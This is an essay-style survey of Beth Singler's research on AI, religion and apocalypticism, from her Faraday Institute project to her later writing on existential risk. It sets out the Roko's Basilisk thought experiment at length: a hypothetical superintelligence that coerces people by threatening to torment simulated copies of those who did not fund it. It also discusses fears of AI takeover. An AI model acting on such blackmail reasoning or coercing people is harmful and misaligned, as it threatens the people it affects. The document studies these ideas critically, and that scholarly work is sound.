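# Beth Singler's Research on AI, Religion and Apocalyptic Narratives at the Faraday Institute

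## The Faraday Institute project and its questions, 2016 to 2018

Beth Singler is an anthropologist who studies how people talk about artificial intelligence, and especially how that talk resembles religion. From February 2016 to October 2018 she was a research associate at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge. There she began to write about people who expect superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Many of them are atheists, yet they speak of judgment, salvation, prophecy and the end of the world. Singler calls this outlook AI apocalypticism, the expectation that AI will end the present world, either by destroying humanity or by transforming it for the better. She continued this work at Homerton College, Cambridge, from 2018 and at the University of Zurich from 2022. Her fieldwork provides evidence about what people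 say and do about AI, but it cannot show whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### A project on human identity

Denis Alexander and Robert White founded the Faraday Institute in 2006, according to the John Templeton Foundation, a major funder of work on science and religion. On its *Academic Research* page, the institute says it has a Christian ethos while encouraging engagement with a wide range of opinions. In Singler's time it was part of St Edmund's College, Cambridge.

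Her post was funded from a much larger grant. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which follows the wishes of its donor, the investor Sir John Templeton, gave the institute $5,813,304 for work running from April 2015 to September 2018, with White as director. That figure, from the foundation's *The Science of Human Flourishing* page, covered six sub-projects, including Singler's "Human Identity in the Age of Nearly Human Machines" and others on subjects as varied as mystical experience and purpose in biology.

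Her two senior colleagues there were John Wyatt, a neonatal paediatrician, and Peter Robinson, a Cambridge computer scientist. Wyatt, Singler and Robinson explained in their proposal, *Human identity in an age of machines*, published by the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, that their main concern was humanoid robots and simulated empathy. They wanted to know whether human and machine abilities were really converging, and whether this would change what people take a human being to be. The proposal hypothesised that more frequent and more intense dealings with intelligent machines are changing both popular and scholarly ideas of human identity. Its five research questions covered the picture of human nature in films and novels, the Jewish and Christian teaching that God made human beings in his image, the support that convincing simulations might lend to materialism, the use of robots as companions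 for vulnerable people, and regulation.

None of the five concerns the end of the world. Singler appears to have added that theme herself. In *Don't Read This Post*, Singler (2016) announced the project's first piece of research in March 2016, within two months of her arrival. It was a conference paper on Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. By September she had spoken on related subjects in Canterbury, Oxford, Belfast and Wolverhampton.

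Her position also differed from her host's. *The Science of Human Flourishing* (2020), the Faraday Institute's closing summary of the grant, concluded that AI can mimic many human responses but "lacks creativity and personhood". Singler has never committed herself to that view. In AI and Faith's *Interview with Beth Singler, Cambridge-based researcher on AI and Religion*, she said of the creation of artificial life that she was "generally agnostic about whether it could happen". Her papers do not give a Christian verdict on AI, though a reader who knows who hosted and funded the research might expect one.

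### From the Indigo Children to AI

Singler trained as a scholar of new religious movements, the term researchers use instead of "cult" for religions of recent origin. Her doctoral thesis, which became a book in 2017, was an ethnography of the Indigo Children, the New Age idea that certain children and adults are a new kind of person. Believers describe it in language taken partly from spirituality and partly from evolution, so she had already spent years with people who expressed spiritual hopes in scientific vocabulary.

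She had also written about Jediism, the religion named after the Jedi of the *Star Wars* films. Some people wrote "Jedi" on the British census forms of 2001 and 2011 as a joke, often because they resented the question about religion. In January 2020, she told the Religious Studies Project, a podcast, that the joke had consequences, because the more people talk about a thing, the more legitimate it seems. Singler applied this lesson to AI, and she treats religious jokes about machines as evidence because the joker has still used a religious image.

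People who shared hopes or fears about AI looked familiar to Singler because they lived far apart and met on forums and through hashtags, as members of recent religious movements often do. In *Reality Robots and Religion or of Christians and Computer Scientists*, Singler (2016) argued that even very secular talk about AI draws on Christian eschatology, the teaching about the end of the world, judgment and what follows. She argued that this influence can underlie predictions about the technology, lend certain individuals charisma and help to attract funding. She therefore wanted to apply scholars of religion's long experience with prophets and their followings to a field that considers itself secular.

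Singler used the concept of implicit religion for this purpose. Edward Bailey, a British scholar of religion, used the term for commitments and practices that work like religion among people who do not call them religious. Singler (2017), in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, applied it to the expectation that a coming superintelligence will be a being with aims of its own. Observers apply the label, and the people they describe often reject it. The concept is also easy to apply too broadly, because almost any strong commitment, such as to a football club, can be made to fit. Singler's use of it is most convincing where she identifies a particular religious argument or story that recurs in a secular setting, and weaker where the only similarity is intensity of feeling.

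### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

In everyday English an apocalypse is a catastrophe. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, give the older meaning, a text that reports a divine revelation or "unveiling". Early Jewish and Christian apocalypses describe destruction, but they are also very hopeful. God overthrows the oppressors, makes a perfect world and raises the righteous in new bodies. In this older sense, someone who expects AI to abolish death is as much an apocalyptic thinker as someone who expects it to kill everybody.

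Two modern ideas carry most of the hope. Transhumanism is the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, suffering and death. The singularity is a predicted point after which technological change, usually driven by AI, becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. (Singler sometimes uses "the Singularity" for the superintelligent AI itself, as some of the people she studies do.)

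Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion then at Manhattan College in New York, had connected these ideas to the ancient texts some years before Singler arrived at the Faraday. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) examined popular science books, mainly those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men tell roughly the same story. Computer hardware improves exponentially until machines match human intelligence, and soon afterwards they far surpass it. Humans keep up only by merging with machines, and the resulting minds spread through the universe in what Moravec calls a "Mind Fire".

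Geraci argued that this story takes its structure from works such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra, a Jewish apocalypse. It divides the world into mind and software on one side and body and hardware on the other. The people who tell it feel alienated from their present condition because biological brains learn slowly and bodies die. They expect to enter a glorious new world of computation by uploading their minds into machines, much as the righteous were to enter heaven in purified bodies. Geraci also found a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. In the AI version, technology first creates a paradise on earth and then displaces biological life, with evolution or technological progress taking the role of God.

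The resemblance is detailed enough to be hard to dismiss, but it is harder to show that the futurists borrowed the structure. Moravec and Kurzweil may have absorbed the plot from a culture full of it, or the fear of death may produce similar stories wherever people feel it. Singler leans towards cultural inheritance. She thinks even aggressive atheists draw on the idea of God they grew up around, usually a single, all-powerful one, when they picture AI. But when she raised on the podcast whether something in human beings always returns to these story patterns, she answered "I don't know". Syed Mustafa Ali, a critic in the same 2019 symposium, objected instead that Geraci had ignored the history and politics of race and colonialism.

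Geraci's thesis in this form rests mainly on what a few well-known authors published. It leaves unclear how far people who read such books, or argue about them online, think the same way, and Singler's fieldwork addresses this question.

### Three arguments for studying AI and religion

Singler made the general case for studying AI and religion as guest editor of a special issue of the journal *Implicit Religion*, dated 2017 and published in 2018. She gave three arguments in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Religion For the Religious Studies Scholar* (Singler, 2017).

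One argument is that AI will change religion because it will change society, and the two are bound up with each other. Singler has described how religious groups often respond to a new technology. They may reject it, then adopt it, then adapt it to their own ends until nobody remarks on it. The Church of England, for example, held a press conference to launch a program for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that recited the Lord's Prayer. The argument is sound but general, since it would apply equally to the printing press, and Singler herself is wary of calling AI revolutionary.

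Another argument is that AI may reinvigorate existing religion and prompt new religious movements. By 2017 there was at least one example, the church of AI founded by the engineer Anthony Levandowski, and Singler cites press reports on it. She found that people usually respond to this argument by doubting whether the followers of such groups are serious, an objection she had already met with other new movements. She returns to AI-centred religions at length in her later work in Cambridge and Zurich.

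The remaining argument, about personhood, is the most specific to AI. The possibility that a machine is an intelligent being raises the question of what counts as a person, which religions have answered from their own theology for centuries. This argument is Singler's closest to the Faraday proposal, which addressed the image of God.

Looking back in the AI and Faith interview, Singler thought disruption probably mattered most for the near future, while personhood got religious leaders talking. She had also added a fourth argument, about atheism. Some strong critics of religion cite the story of ever more rational machines as a reason to expect religion to disappear. This is a version of the secularisation thesis, the claim that religion declines as societies become more modern and technological. Singler disputes that thesis and regards atheism as one of the influences on how people imagine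 AI rather than a neutral position from which to judge it.

### Fieldwork and its limits

The Faraday proposal included small group discussions and semi-structured interviews with academics. But for her work on AI apocalypticism, Singler relied mostly on participant observation, in which the researcher joins a group's activities and records what happens, because she found it more flexible than formal interviews. She took part in the discussions at a transhumanist conference. On internet forums she practised digital ethnography, the long-term observation of an online community, and mostly read without posting ("lurking").

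A researcher who only reads forum posts does not disturb the conversation, but she cannot ask posters whether they meant a remark seriously. To protect the people she studied, Singler withheld the names of conference speakers and forum contributors, as well as the conference's location. She made an exception for one prominent figure who already wrote and spoke in public. The anonymity is good ethical practice, but it prevents other scholars from checking her account of the conference against the participants' own.

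Singler openly acknowledges that her research is small in scale. Scientists have told her that talking to "like five people" proves little, and she replies that she looks for moments when the mixing of AI and religion becomes visible. Such moments can show that a way of talking exists and how it works, but not how common it is.

She also withholds judgment on whether the beliefs are true. When she announced the Basilisk paper, she wrote that it would not debate the thought experiment's "logic, or validity", and she has since described herself as agnostic about truth claims in general, including those of the old religions. This restraint is also logically sound, because a prediction that resembles a prophecy can still come true.

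### Films, evidence and workshops

Singler had worked as a freelance script editor before her doctorate, and film became the most visible part of her time at the Faraday. In April 2016 a Cambridge scheme backed by the Wellcome Trust gave her £4,000 to make *Pain in the Machine*, a short documentary on whether robots should feel pain and the first of four films. Its interviewees included theologians and philosophers. A recurring question was whether anyone should build such machines at all if they would only add to the suffering in the universe. In November 2017 the film won the Arts and Humanities Research Council's award for best research film of the year, which came with £2,000 towards the next film.

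Singler gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on AI that same month. According to her curriculum vitae, the committee's final report, *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, cited her research and the films. Such a citation shows that the committee noticed her work, but not that her work changed a recommendation.

The workshops with faith leaders also began at the Faraday. Singler found that the Religion Media Centre was planning similar events, as was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre where she was also an associate fellow. They worked together on the Faith and AI project, which brought together people from many religions from May 2017 to June 2019, with some meetings at St George's House in Windsor Castle. The organisers added talks on what the technology could do, so that participants could take accurate information home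 to their communities.

In these years Singler influenced public and scholarly debate. She took no part in technical safety research, the work of making AI systems behave as their designers intend, but she had some contact with AI companies. In 2018 she co-chaired the advisory board of a forum on ethical AI, run by the Royal Society of Arts and Google DeepMind, which planned citizens' juries. She also gave a talk at DeepMind on stories about AI. The Templeton grant ended on 30 September 2018. The next day the institute left St Edmund's College to become an independent charity, and that October Singler moved to Homerton as a junior research fellow in artificial intelligence.

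## Roko's Basilisk read as implicit religion, 2016 to 2018

Singler's first case came from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and decision theory, launched it in 2009, and its stated aim is "refining the art of human rationality". He had also founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its purpose was to develop "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that would reliably preserve what humans value.

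### The thought experiment

On 23 July 2010 a member named Roko posted a dense argument about people who gave money to this work. He supposed that the project succeeds and that the AI pursues what Yudkowsky called "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want after further moral progress. More than 150,000 people die every day, so such an AI would prefer to have existed sooner. It could not change the past, but it might have a fixed policy of punishing anyone who had known about existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) and had not given all their disposable income to reducing it. If those people were already dead, the AI could simulate them and torment the simulations. Many on LessWrong held that an exact copy of a person is that person, so they had reason to fear the copy's pain as their own.

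Someone in 2010 who worked out that the AI would have this policy would have a reason to give more money immediately. The threat would work through the reader's own reasoning, without any signal from the future, and LessWrong members call such influence "acausal". It could only affect people who had thought about it, so reading the post was supposedly dangerous. The name comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which a "basilisk" is an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it.

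The argument depends on an unusual theory of choice. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent picks the action with the best effects. LessWrong's reference page, *Roko's basilisk*, uses the prisoner's dilemma to show the problem with this view. Two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so a causal agent defects even against an exact copy of itself, and each copy gets $1. Under Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, the agent takes into account that its copy will make the same choice, so it cooperates and each copy gets $10.

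Roko extended this idea across time. If a donor can model the future AI accurately, and the AI can model the donor, their decisions are linked even though one comes long before the other. An AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to punish anyone, because the donors would already have given or kept their money, but one that followed timeless decision theory might carry out the threat.

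Roko wanted the institute to choose a different goal for its AI, one that ruled out threats against people trying to reduce existential risk. He did not conclude that everyone should pay. He also suggested that people could escape the threat cheaply by buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to donate any winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favoured, some version of the buyer would win and pay.

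### The ban and Yudkowsky's explanation

Roko mentioned in his post that one person at the institute had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky replied partly in capital letters, called Roko an idiot, and deleted the post and its discussion within four hours. He wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and he banned the topic. The ban lasted until October 2015.

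The ban drew far more attention to the Basilisk than the post had. For several years the main source was *Roko's basilisk*, a page on RationalWiki, a wiki hostile to LessWrong. RationalWiki's editors wrote the page after distressed readers asked them for help. The ban also hid the many counterarguments in the deleted discussions from the people who most needed them.

Many outsiders took the ban as proof that Yudkowsky believed the argument. In 2014 he explained on Reddit that he had thought Roko's version obviously wrong but feared that someone might find a variant that worked. He thought nobody could benefit from reading about it, so he saw no reason to leave it online. He admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled".

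He also objected that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by using resources on punishment, and would do better if people merely believed in the threat. He added that nobody on Earth knows enough about such an AI's reasoning to be open to this kind of blackmail, and that if a person ignores all blackmail, the AI has no reason to attempt it.

Yudkowsky gave this defence four years later, but his 2010 comments partly support it. Even then he doubted that he or anyone else knew enough for the threat to work. But he also told readers not to think about such blackmailers in detail because that might give the blackmailers a motive, and it was reasonable to read this warning as real alarm.

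### The comparison with Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should live as believers, because what they give up is finite and the possible reward and punishment are infinite. Roko's argument involves a similar set of choices.

| Choice | If the punisher exists | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal: live as a believer | Eternal reward | The finite cost of a religious life |
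| Pascal: live as an unbeliever | Eternal punishment | No loss |
| Basilisk: give everything to the work | No punishment | The money and effort |
| Basilisk: know of the AI and hold back | Torment of a simulated copy | No loss |

Suppose, using invented figures, that giving everything would lower a donor's well-being by 100 units and the punishment would lower it by 1,000,000. Roko later put the chance of harm at something like 1 in 500. The expected loss from holding back is then 1,000,000 ÷ 500 = 2,000 units, twenty times the loss from giving, so the donor should give. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be 0.001 units and the donor should keep the money. In Pascal's version, the punishment is infinite, so it outweighs any finite loss at any probability above zero.

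Unlike Pascal's God, who judges everyone, the Basilisk threatens only people who have heard of it. RationalWiki's editors point out that this too has a religious parallel, since many Christian and Islamic theologians have held that God may save people who never heard the true faith, while those who heard and rejected it go to hell. A bigger difference is that human beings would have to build the Basilisk. Pascal's gambler cannot affect whether God exists, but a frightened donor could try to stop the AI project, or at least change its goal, as Roko wanted.

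The usual objection to Pascal's wager also applies to the Basilisk: there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe out of self-interest. If a second, equally likely AI would torture everyone who helped to build AI, giving now has an expected loss of 100 + 2,000 = 2,100 units, against 2,000 for holding back, so the donor should keep the money. Yudkowsky noted in the original discussion that an opposing AI was just as easy to imagine, and Roko accepted the objection in 2020.

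The two threats cancel only if the AIs are about equally likely. With these numbers, there is again a case for giving if the probability of Roko's AI exceeds that of its rival by more than 1 in 10,000. The many-gods objection is therefore stronger when combined with Yudkowsky's argument that an AI that tortures people could not be Friendly, because torture goes against ordinary human values.

### The charge about donations

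Critics also accused LessWrong of using the Basilisk to raise money for MIRI. The likeness to Pascal's wager encouraged this charge, because the wager is an argument for accepting the bet. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong member, replied in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that Roko had argued the opposite. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Bensinger added that those who repeated the charge never cited anyone who had used the argument to ask for donations.

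He was right about Roko's conclusion but did not discuss the lottery scheme, which was a way to direct money to AI research. In a 2016 survey, members who called the argument correct accounted for about 5 per cent of reported donations to MIRI, roughly their share of the respondents.

### Singler's argument

Singler first presented her reading in May 2016, at the Denton Conference on Implicit Religion, and published it in 2018 as *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. In the abstract she writes of the thought experiment's "debt to older forms of religious argument". She also treats LessWrong members' expectation of a Singularity with agency as implicit religion in Bailey's sense. She thinks this matters because the same people want to perfect human rationality, treat religion as its opposite and deride "Goddists". Her references include RationalWiki's copy of the deleted post, as well as Yudkowsky's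 2014 explanation and LessWrong's own page, so she had access to the forum's defence.

When Singler announced the conference paper, she described what LessWrong and similar forums were doing as "moral boundary making" between the religious and the secular. A member who calls an idea religious usually means that a rational person should not hold it. The LessWrong post *Raising the Sanity Waterline* is a clear example. Its author infers from a scientist's religious belief that the scientist lacks an explicit understanding of what counts as evidence. In July 2016 Singler gave a talk titled "LessWrong = Less Religious?".

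The Basilisk suited her purpose because an argument about judgment and punishment after death had appeared inside a group that defined itself by rejecting such arguments. In *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, an article on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, she found it interesting that "this explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes". Years later, on a podcast that the Templeton World Charity Foundation supports, she still called the thought experiment "very clearly an example of implicit religiosity".

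Singler declined to judge the Basilisk's logic, but she still had to describe it accurately, because the Basilisk differs most from a religious threat in how its punishment is supposed to work.

### How close the resemblance is

In her 2016 announcement, Singler wrote that a "hypothetical, but inevitable" AI would punish people according to its "intrinsic utilitarian principles", using perfect simulations based on their data. Roko had written only of an "ominous possibility". Singler called the threat acausal but did not mention timeless decision theory.

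Utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, explains why the AI would want earlier donations. Roko needed the decision theory to explain how torture after the event could produce them. The theory makes the punishment more like nuclear deterrence, in which a government commits itself to a retaliation that would be pointless once the missiles had landed. Without the theory, the AI looks like a God who punishes sinners because they deserve it, so Singler's summary makes the Basilisk sound more like divine judgment than the original post did.

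Some of Roko's wording supports her. He called the punishment "oh-so-very utilitarian", and he imagined the future as "a living hell" for many people then working to reduce existential risk, perhaps "the least generous half" of them. People who had ignored the problem, however, would enjoy "a world of fun and plenty", whereas in the Christian last judgment indifference does not lead to paradise.

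Singler's point about agency also needs some care. She uses "singularity" for the AI itself, but Roko used it for an explosion of machine intelligence and called the AI a "singleton". In decision theory, an agent can be any algorithm that chooses between actions, so calling an AI an agent need not involve reverence. The religious resemblance comes from the kind of agent Roko described, which is benevolent, knows what each person did and can recreate the dead to punish them.

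### Whether one post can stand for a community

Singler's abstract also refers to "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. The uproar is well documented. The early evidence of anxiety concerns the person with nightmares, the readers Yudkowsky mentioned without giving a number, and those who wrote to RationalWiki. In the 2016 survey, about a fifth of those who answered said they had felt some anxiety about the Basilisk, though few had worried for more than an hour. According to Bensinger, other members promptly rejected Roko's argument. Gwern, a member quoted on LessWrong's page, said that only a few people seemed to take it very seriously. Both men were defending their own forum, but the survey also found that few respondents accepted the argument. Only about one in twenty of those who answered that question called it correct. Anyone with a few "karma" points, earned through other members' votes,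 could post on LessWrong, so the appearance of Roko's essay there did not imply that anyone agreed with it.

The Basilisk is therefore weak evidence of what LessWrong members believed. Bailey's concept is about commitment, and few of them were committed to this idea. Singler's case gets more support from RationalWiki's editors, who write that leading members rejected the conclusion but accepted almost all the premises, including that a superintelligence is coming and that a copy of a person is that person. The expectation of superintelligence could inspire commitment. One member described working as a programmer and giving as much as possible to the institute. In her abstract, Singler identifies this expectation as implicit religion, and her case is stronger for it than for the Basilisk alone.

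Members also noticed the religious likeness. Singler found that some recognised Pascal's wager in the post at the time, and that others said they had first heard the idea in Sunday school. Yudkowsky had coined the term "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for arguments in which an enormous payoff outweighs a tiny probability. One respondent quoted in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* called the Basilisk a "Rational Devil" alongside the "Rational Messiah" of superintelligent AI, and thought it "silly and mildly off-putting".

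These reactions complicate Singler's description of a secular community returning to religious tropes, because members could see the trope and mock it. They fit her claim about boundaries much better, since comparing the argument to Sunday school was a quick way to place it outside rational discussion. Bensinger resisted the comparison itself and blamed the story about donations partly on "the temptation to round off weird ideas to the nearest religious trope". A critic could make the same objection to Singler, which would be strongest where her summary omits the decision theory.

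## Hope and despair about AI, and the dispute over real risk

Singler used the Basilisk again in a 2019 article in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, this time as an example of fear. The article was part of the Faraday project and grew out of her keynote lecture at a symposium in Bedford on 5 and 6 April 2018. The host was CenSAMM, a centre that studies apocalyptic and millenarian movements, which expect a sudden and total transformation of the world. Geraci gave the other keynote. According to the programme, CenSAMM's *Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalypse*, Singler also advised on the event, and her lecture distinguished prediction, which states what will happen, from prophecy, which also passes moral judgment on the audience.

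### An anthropology of anxiety

Singler calls her approach an "anthropology of anxiety". It involves finding moments when people express fear, describing the form the fear takes, and asking how their culture shaped it. Anxiety involves imagining pain as well as remembering it, and people draw on their culture to imagine it. One of her examples comes from the Druze, a Middle Eastern religious community that believes in reincarnation. A Druze child who is afraid of water may explain that he drowned in an earlier life. People who expect an AI apocalypse look for signs of the future in a similar way to how the child looks for traces of the past.

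Singler applied the approach to two groups. One expected technology to make human life far better, which she calls existential hope. The other expected it to leave humanity dominated and worse off, which she calls existential despair. She counts both as forms of anxiety, because people who long for a transformed future are troubled by the present.

### Hope at a transhumanist conference

The hopeful group was a philosophical society founded by undergraduates. It held a two-day conference at a British university in March 2016. Its Facebook group had 681 members, but Singler saw only about 60 people at the event. Most were young white men studying philosophy or scientific subjects. On the first day she counted four men for every woman. The society wanted to use reason alone to discover a rule that could guide every other ethical decision.

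A speaker whom Singler calls E, the leader of a separate transhumanist organisation, argued for "phasing out suffering". E said evolution had left people prone to discontent and greed, and proposed using technology to make them happier from birth. Audience members objected by citing Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. E replied that Huxley had described a stagnant society. E associated low moods with defeat and subordination, and so expected happier people to be more active and want to explore. The discussion then turned to "posthumans", descendants so altered that they might not be recognisable as human, and to the possibility that they could leave Earth.

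Singler applies Geraci's parallel with the resurrected righteous to these descendants, with technology again in the role of God. In a session for newcomers, she also suggested to participants that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk of God as the foundation of morality. They strongly denied it, but Singler kept her view and added that transhumanists draw on religious language "perhaps unconsciously".

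She may be right, but on those terms her claim would have gained support if the speakers had agreed, and it loses none when they deny it. Evidence about what the speakers had read, or the religion they grew up with, could have helped to show whether they borrowed the ideas or the resemblance was a coincidence. The only religious precedent E named was Buddhism, which does not fit easily with a Christian origin.

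### Despair on LessWrong and Twitter

Singler's example of despair about AI came from LessWrong, whose members she described using their 2016 survey. Their average age was 28, men outnumbered women by about five to one, and 84.2 per cent of those who answered the question held no religious views. Only 29.9 per cent came from families without religion, so most of the nonreligious members had some religion in their family background. This supports Singler's idea of cultural inheritance better than anything she reports from the conference.

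Her main evidence of despair on the forum is the Basilisk and the distress that Yudkowsky said it had caused. Since few members accepted the argument, this is weak evidence about the community. She also cites a Twitter exchange from June 2018 to show that the idea affects people's decisions about their lives. But the user said only that they would choose not to have children if such an AI would make every child born from now on suffer. Nothing in the exchange shows that the user expected this to happen.

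Singler found clearer examples in reactions to a robot video. On 11 October 2018, Boston Dynamics released footage of its humanoid robot, Atlas, leaping over obstacles. Twitter users responded with short cries of alarm, memes and references to science fiction. One wrote "Kill it now", and another asked whether people remembered Skynet, the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. LessWrong members wrote much longer, philosophical arguments about AI, but Singler finds anxiety in both places. Some of the tweets were jokes, as she acknowledges, and readers cannot tell from the words alone how frightened the jokers were.

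### "Mind out of place"

To explain such fears, Singler adapted an idea from the British anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Soil belongs in a garden, but it becomes dirt on a kitchen table because it breaks the order people expect. Singler proposes that AI disturbs people as "mind out of place", a mind where they did not expect one. The Basilisk is an extreme case, a mind that does not yet exist but seems to threaten people now.

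Singler connects this with liminality, a term in anthropology for the middle stage of a ritual, when a person has left one status but not yet entered the next. Anthropologists also use it for beings that cross familiar categories, such as ghosts, which are not clearly alive or dead.

During the conference, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was playing a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and won. One of the conference speakers was pleased because he had won a bet about when a machine would do this, while a Twitter user who had watched a game wrote "NOW I'm scared". The contrast fits Singler's explanation, since the speaker had expected to find a mind, or something like one, at the Go board. But surprise doesn't explain all fear of AI. Yudkowsky expected superintelligence more firmly than most people did, and he feared it partly for that reason. Singler's idea explains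 the shock of an eerie video better than it explains a settled worry about the long term.

### Prophecy, tithes and donations

Singler argues that apocalyptic beliefs lead to action as well as talk. Prophets tell an audience what is wrong with it and what to do. Kurzweil implies that people fall short now when he forecasts that merging with machines will make them funnier, sexier and better at music. E told the young academics at the conference that they should "not just be writing articles in journals".

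Singler's most concrete example is a pledge from Giving What We Can, an organisation within effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. Signatories make a legally non-binding promise to give at least 10 per cent of their income, for life or until they retire, to whichever organisations can best improve other people's lives. Singler calls this "secular tithing", after the tenth of income that many Christians have given to their church. The two practices are very similar in form, but the pledge does not mention AI, and a signatory could keep it by paying for malaria nets.

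Singler reasons that effective altruists who expect a superintelligence to be the best source of human flourishing would logically pay for its creation. She also notes that other donors want to prevent a dangerous AI from doing harm, but she treats both aims as ways of bringing a prophesied future into being.

In 2010 the two aims were hard to separate, because the Singularity Institute wanted to develop a friendly superintelligence and a single donation could serve both. They are easier to distinguish when a donor would be glad to see AI development stop. Someone who funds safety research only because companies are building AI anyway is more like a householder buying a smoke alarm than a believer preparing for the kingdom of God.

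Counting both hope and despair as anxiety creates a wider problem. If an optimist and a pessimist both confirm the thesis, only contentment or indifference could count against it, and contented people rarely organise conferences about changing the world. By the same reasoning, a vaccination campaign would be a form of anxiety. Researchers could test the thesis by measuring anxiety separately from hope, for example by asking transhumanists how often they worry and comparing them with other people of the same age. The thesis would fail if the most hopeful people were no more worried than anyone else. Singler chose her two cases because they illustrated her theme, so they don't test the thesis.

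### Reed's objection

Randall Reed, a scholar of religion at Appalachian State University in North Carolina, asked whether the fear of AI is justified, a question that an anthropologist of anxiety can leave aside when describing the fear. In *A New Pantheon*, Reed (2018) agreed that thinkers and film-makers usually picture AI as a single, wrathful god and that Christian apocalypticism inspired this picture. But in a passage that Singler later quoted, he added that a superintelligence "may become in fact an entity with god-like power" and so endanger humanity.

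Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, replied that Reed had missed how far such scenarios, and the debates about giving AI the right values, are "products of apocalyptic scientistic cultures". "Scientistic" describes people who expect science to answer every kind of question. She pointed out that supposedly factual thought experiments about AI draw on science fiction. Reed had also suggested that a community of many AIs and humans might be safer than one supreme machine, and she called this another thought experiment.

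Reed had asked whether a god-like machine could exist, but her reply explains why people imagine one. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy, since people can learn a fear from stories and still face a real danger.

The history of a belief can show, however, that the belief is poor evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of a dangerous AI at 10 per cent and then learns that a whole community fears one. If people in that culture would tell such stories whether or not the danger was real, their fear is no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. If they were twice as likely to be afraid when the danger was real, it should rise to about 18 per cent. Singler's argument, if it succeeds, is a reason to disregard other people's alarm, but a critic would need evidence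 about the machines to lower the estimate below 10 per cent.

In *Gaps in Our Understanding*, a response to Singler's podcast interview, Reed distinguished whether AI is god-like from whether people treat it as a god, and described Singler's research as addressing only the second question. Reed also thought the power of real algorithms helps explain the religious language. An algorithm can affect what an Uber driver earns, so the driver has a practical reason to hope for its favour. Reed wanted people to move beyond such language and learn to understand and perhaps master the technology.

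In the abstract of his keynote at the 2018 symposium, Geraci wrote that whether the engineers of a technological paradise will succeed is "beside the point". In her own abstract, however, Singler suggested that noticing a mind in the wrong place might be a precautionary survival mechanism, which implies that the fear could sometimes be useful.

Singler's approach can also expose assumptions built into stories about AI. If people imagine one all-powerful AI partly because they live in monotheistic cultures, safety researchers have a reason to examine what would happen with several competing systems. Her approach can also show who gains authority from a prediction and which other problems people overlook because of it. Her later writing concentrates on these questions.

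### Singler on existential risk, 2023 to 2025

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Singler responded with a short essay, *How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Question the Apocalyptic AI*, in Campbell and Cheong's *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture* (2023), a collection by women scholars. The headlines she quoted included one from the next day's *Daily Mail*, "AI could wipe out Humanity!", so the worry had by then spread well beyond the groups in her *Zygon* article.

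Singler described a growing split between people concerned with "AI risk", such as extinction, and those concerned with "AI ethics", who work on present harms such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. She compared it to the division in some faiths between believers who work in the here and now and those who wait for the end. She cited the Millerites as a warning. They were nineteenth-century American Christians who neglected their harvests because they expected Jesus to return.

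Singler also wrote that the existential-risk story presents AI as a "god-to-come" that only certain people can control, and that these same people want regulation on their own terms, which would leave present-day capitalism intact. Her claim about their interests is plausible for the heads of AI companies, who would be subject to the rules, but she offers no evidence that it holds for the other signatories.

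She also describes the feared machine as "fully sentient", which the usual argument does not require. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, describes a common scenario more accurately. In that scenario, a system does damage by pursuing its objective without regard for human values, and it needs no will to power.

*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents AI as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future. The chapter appears in the *Cambridge Companion to Religion and AI*, which Singler edited with Fraser Watts. It argues that groups awaiting salvation flourish in times of social stress, when people want a solution to arrive from outside. On whether AI will save or destroy humanity, it concludes "Probably neither". The resemblance to millenarian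 groups cannot support that forecast. The goal's repeated delay is also weak evidence for it, because engineers have missed deadlines for many things that they later built.

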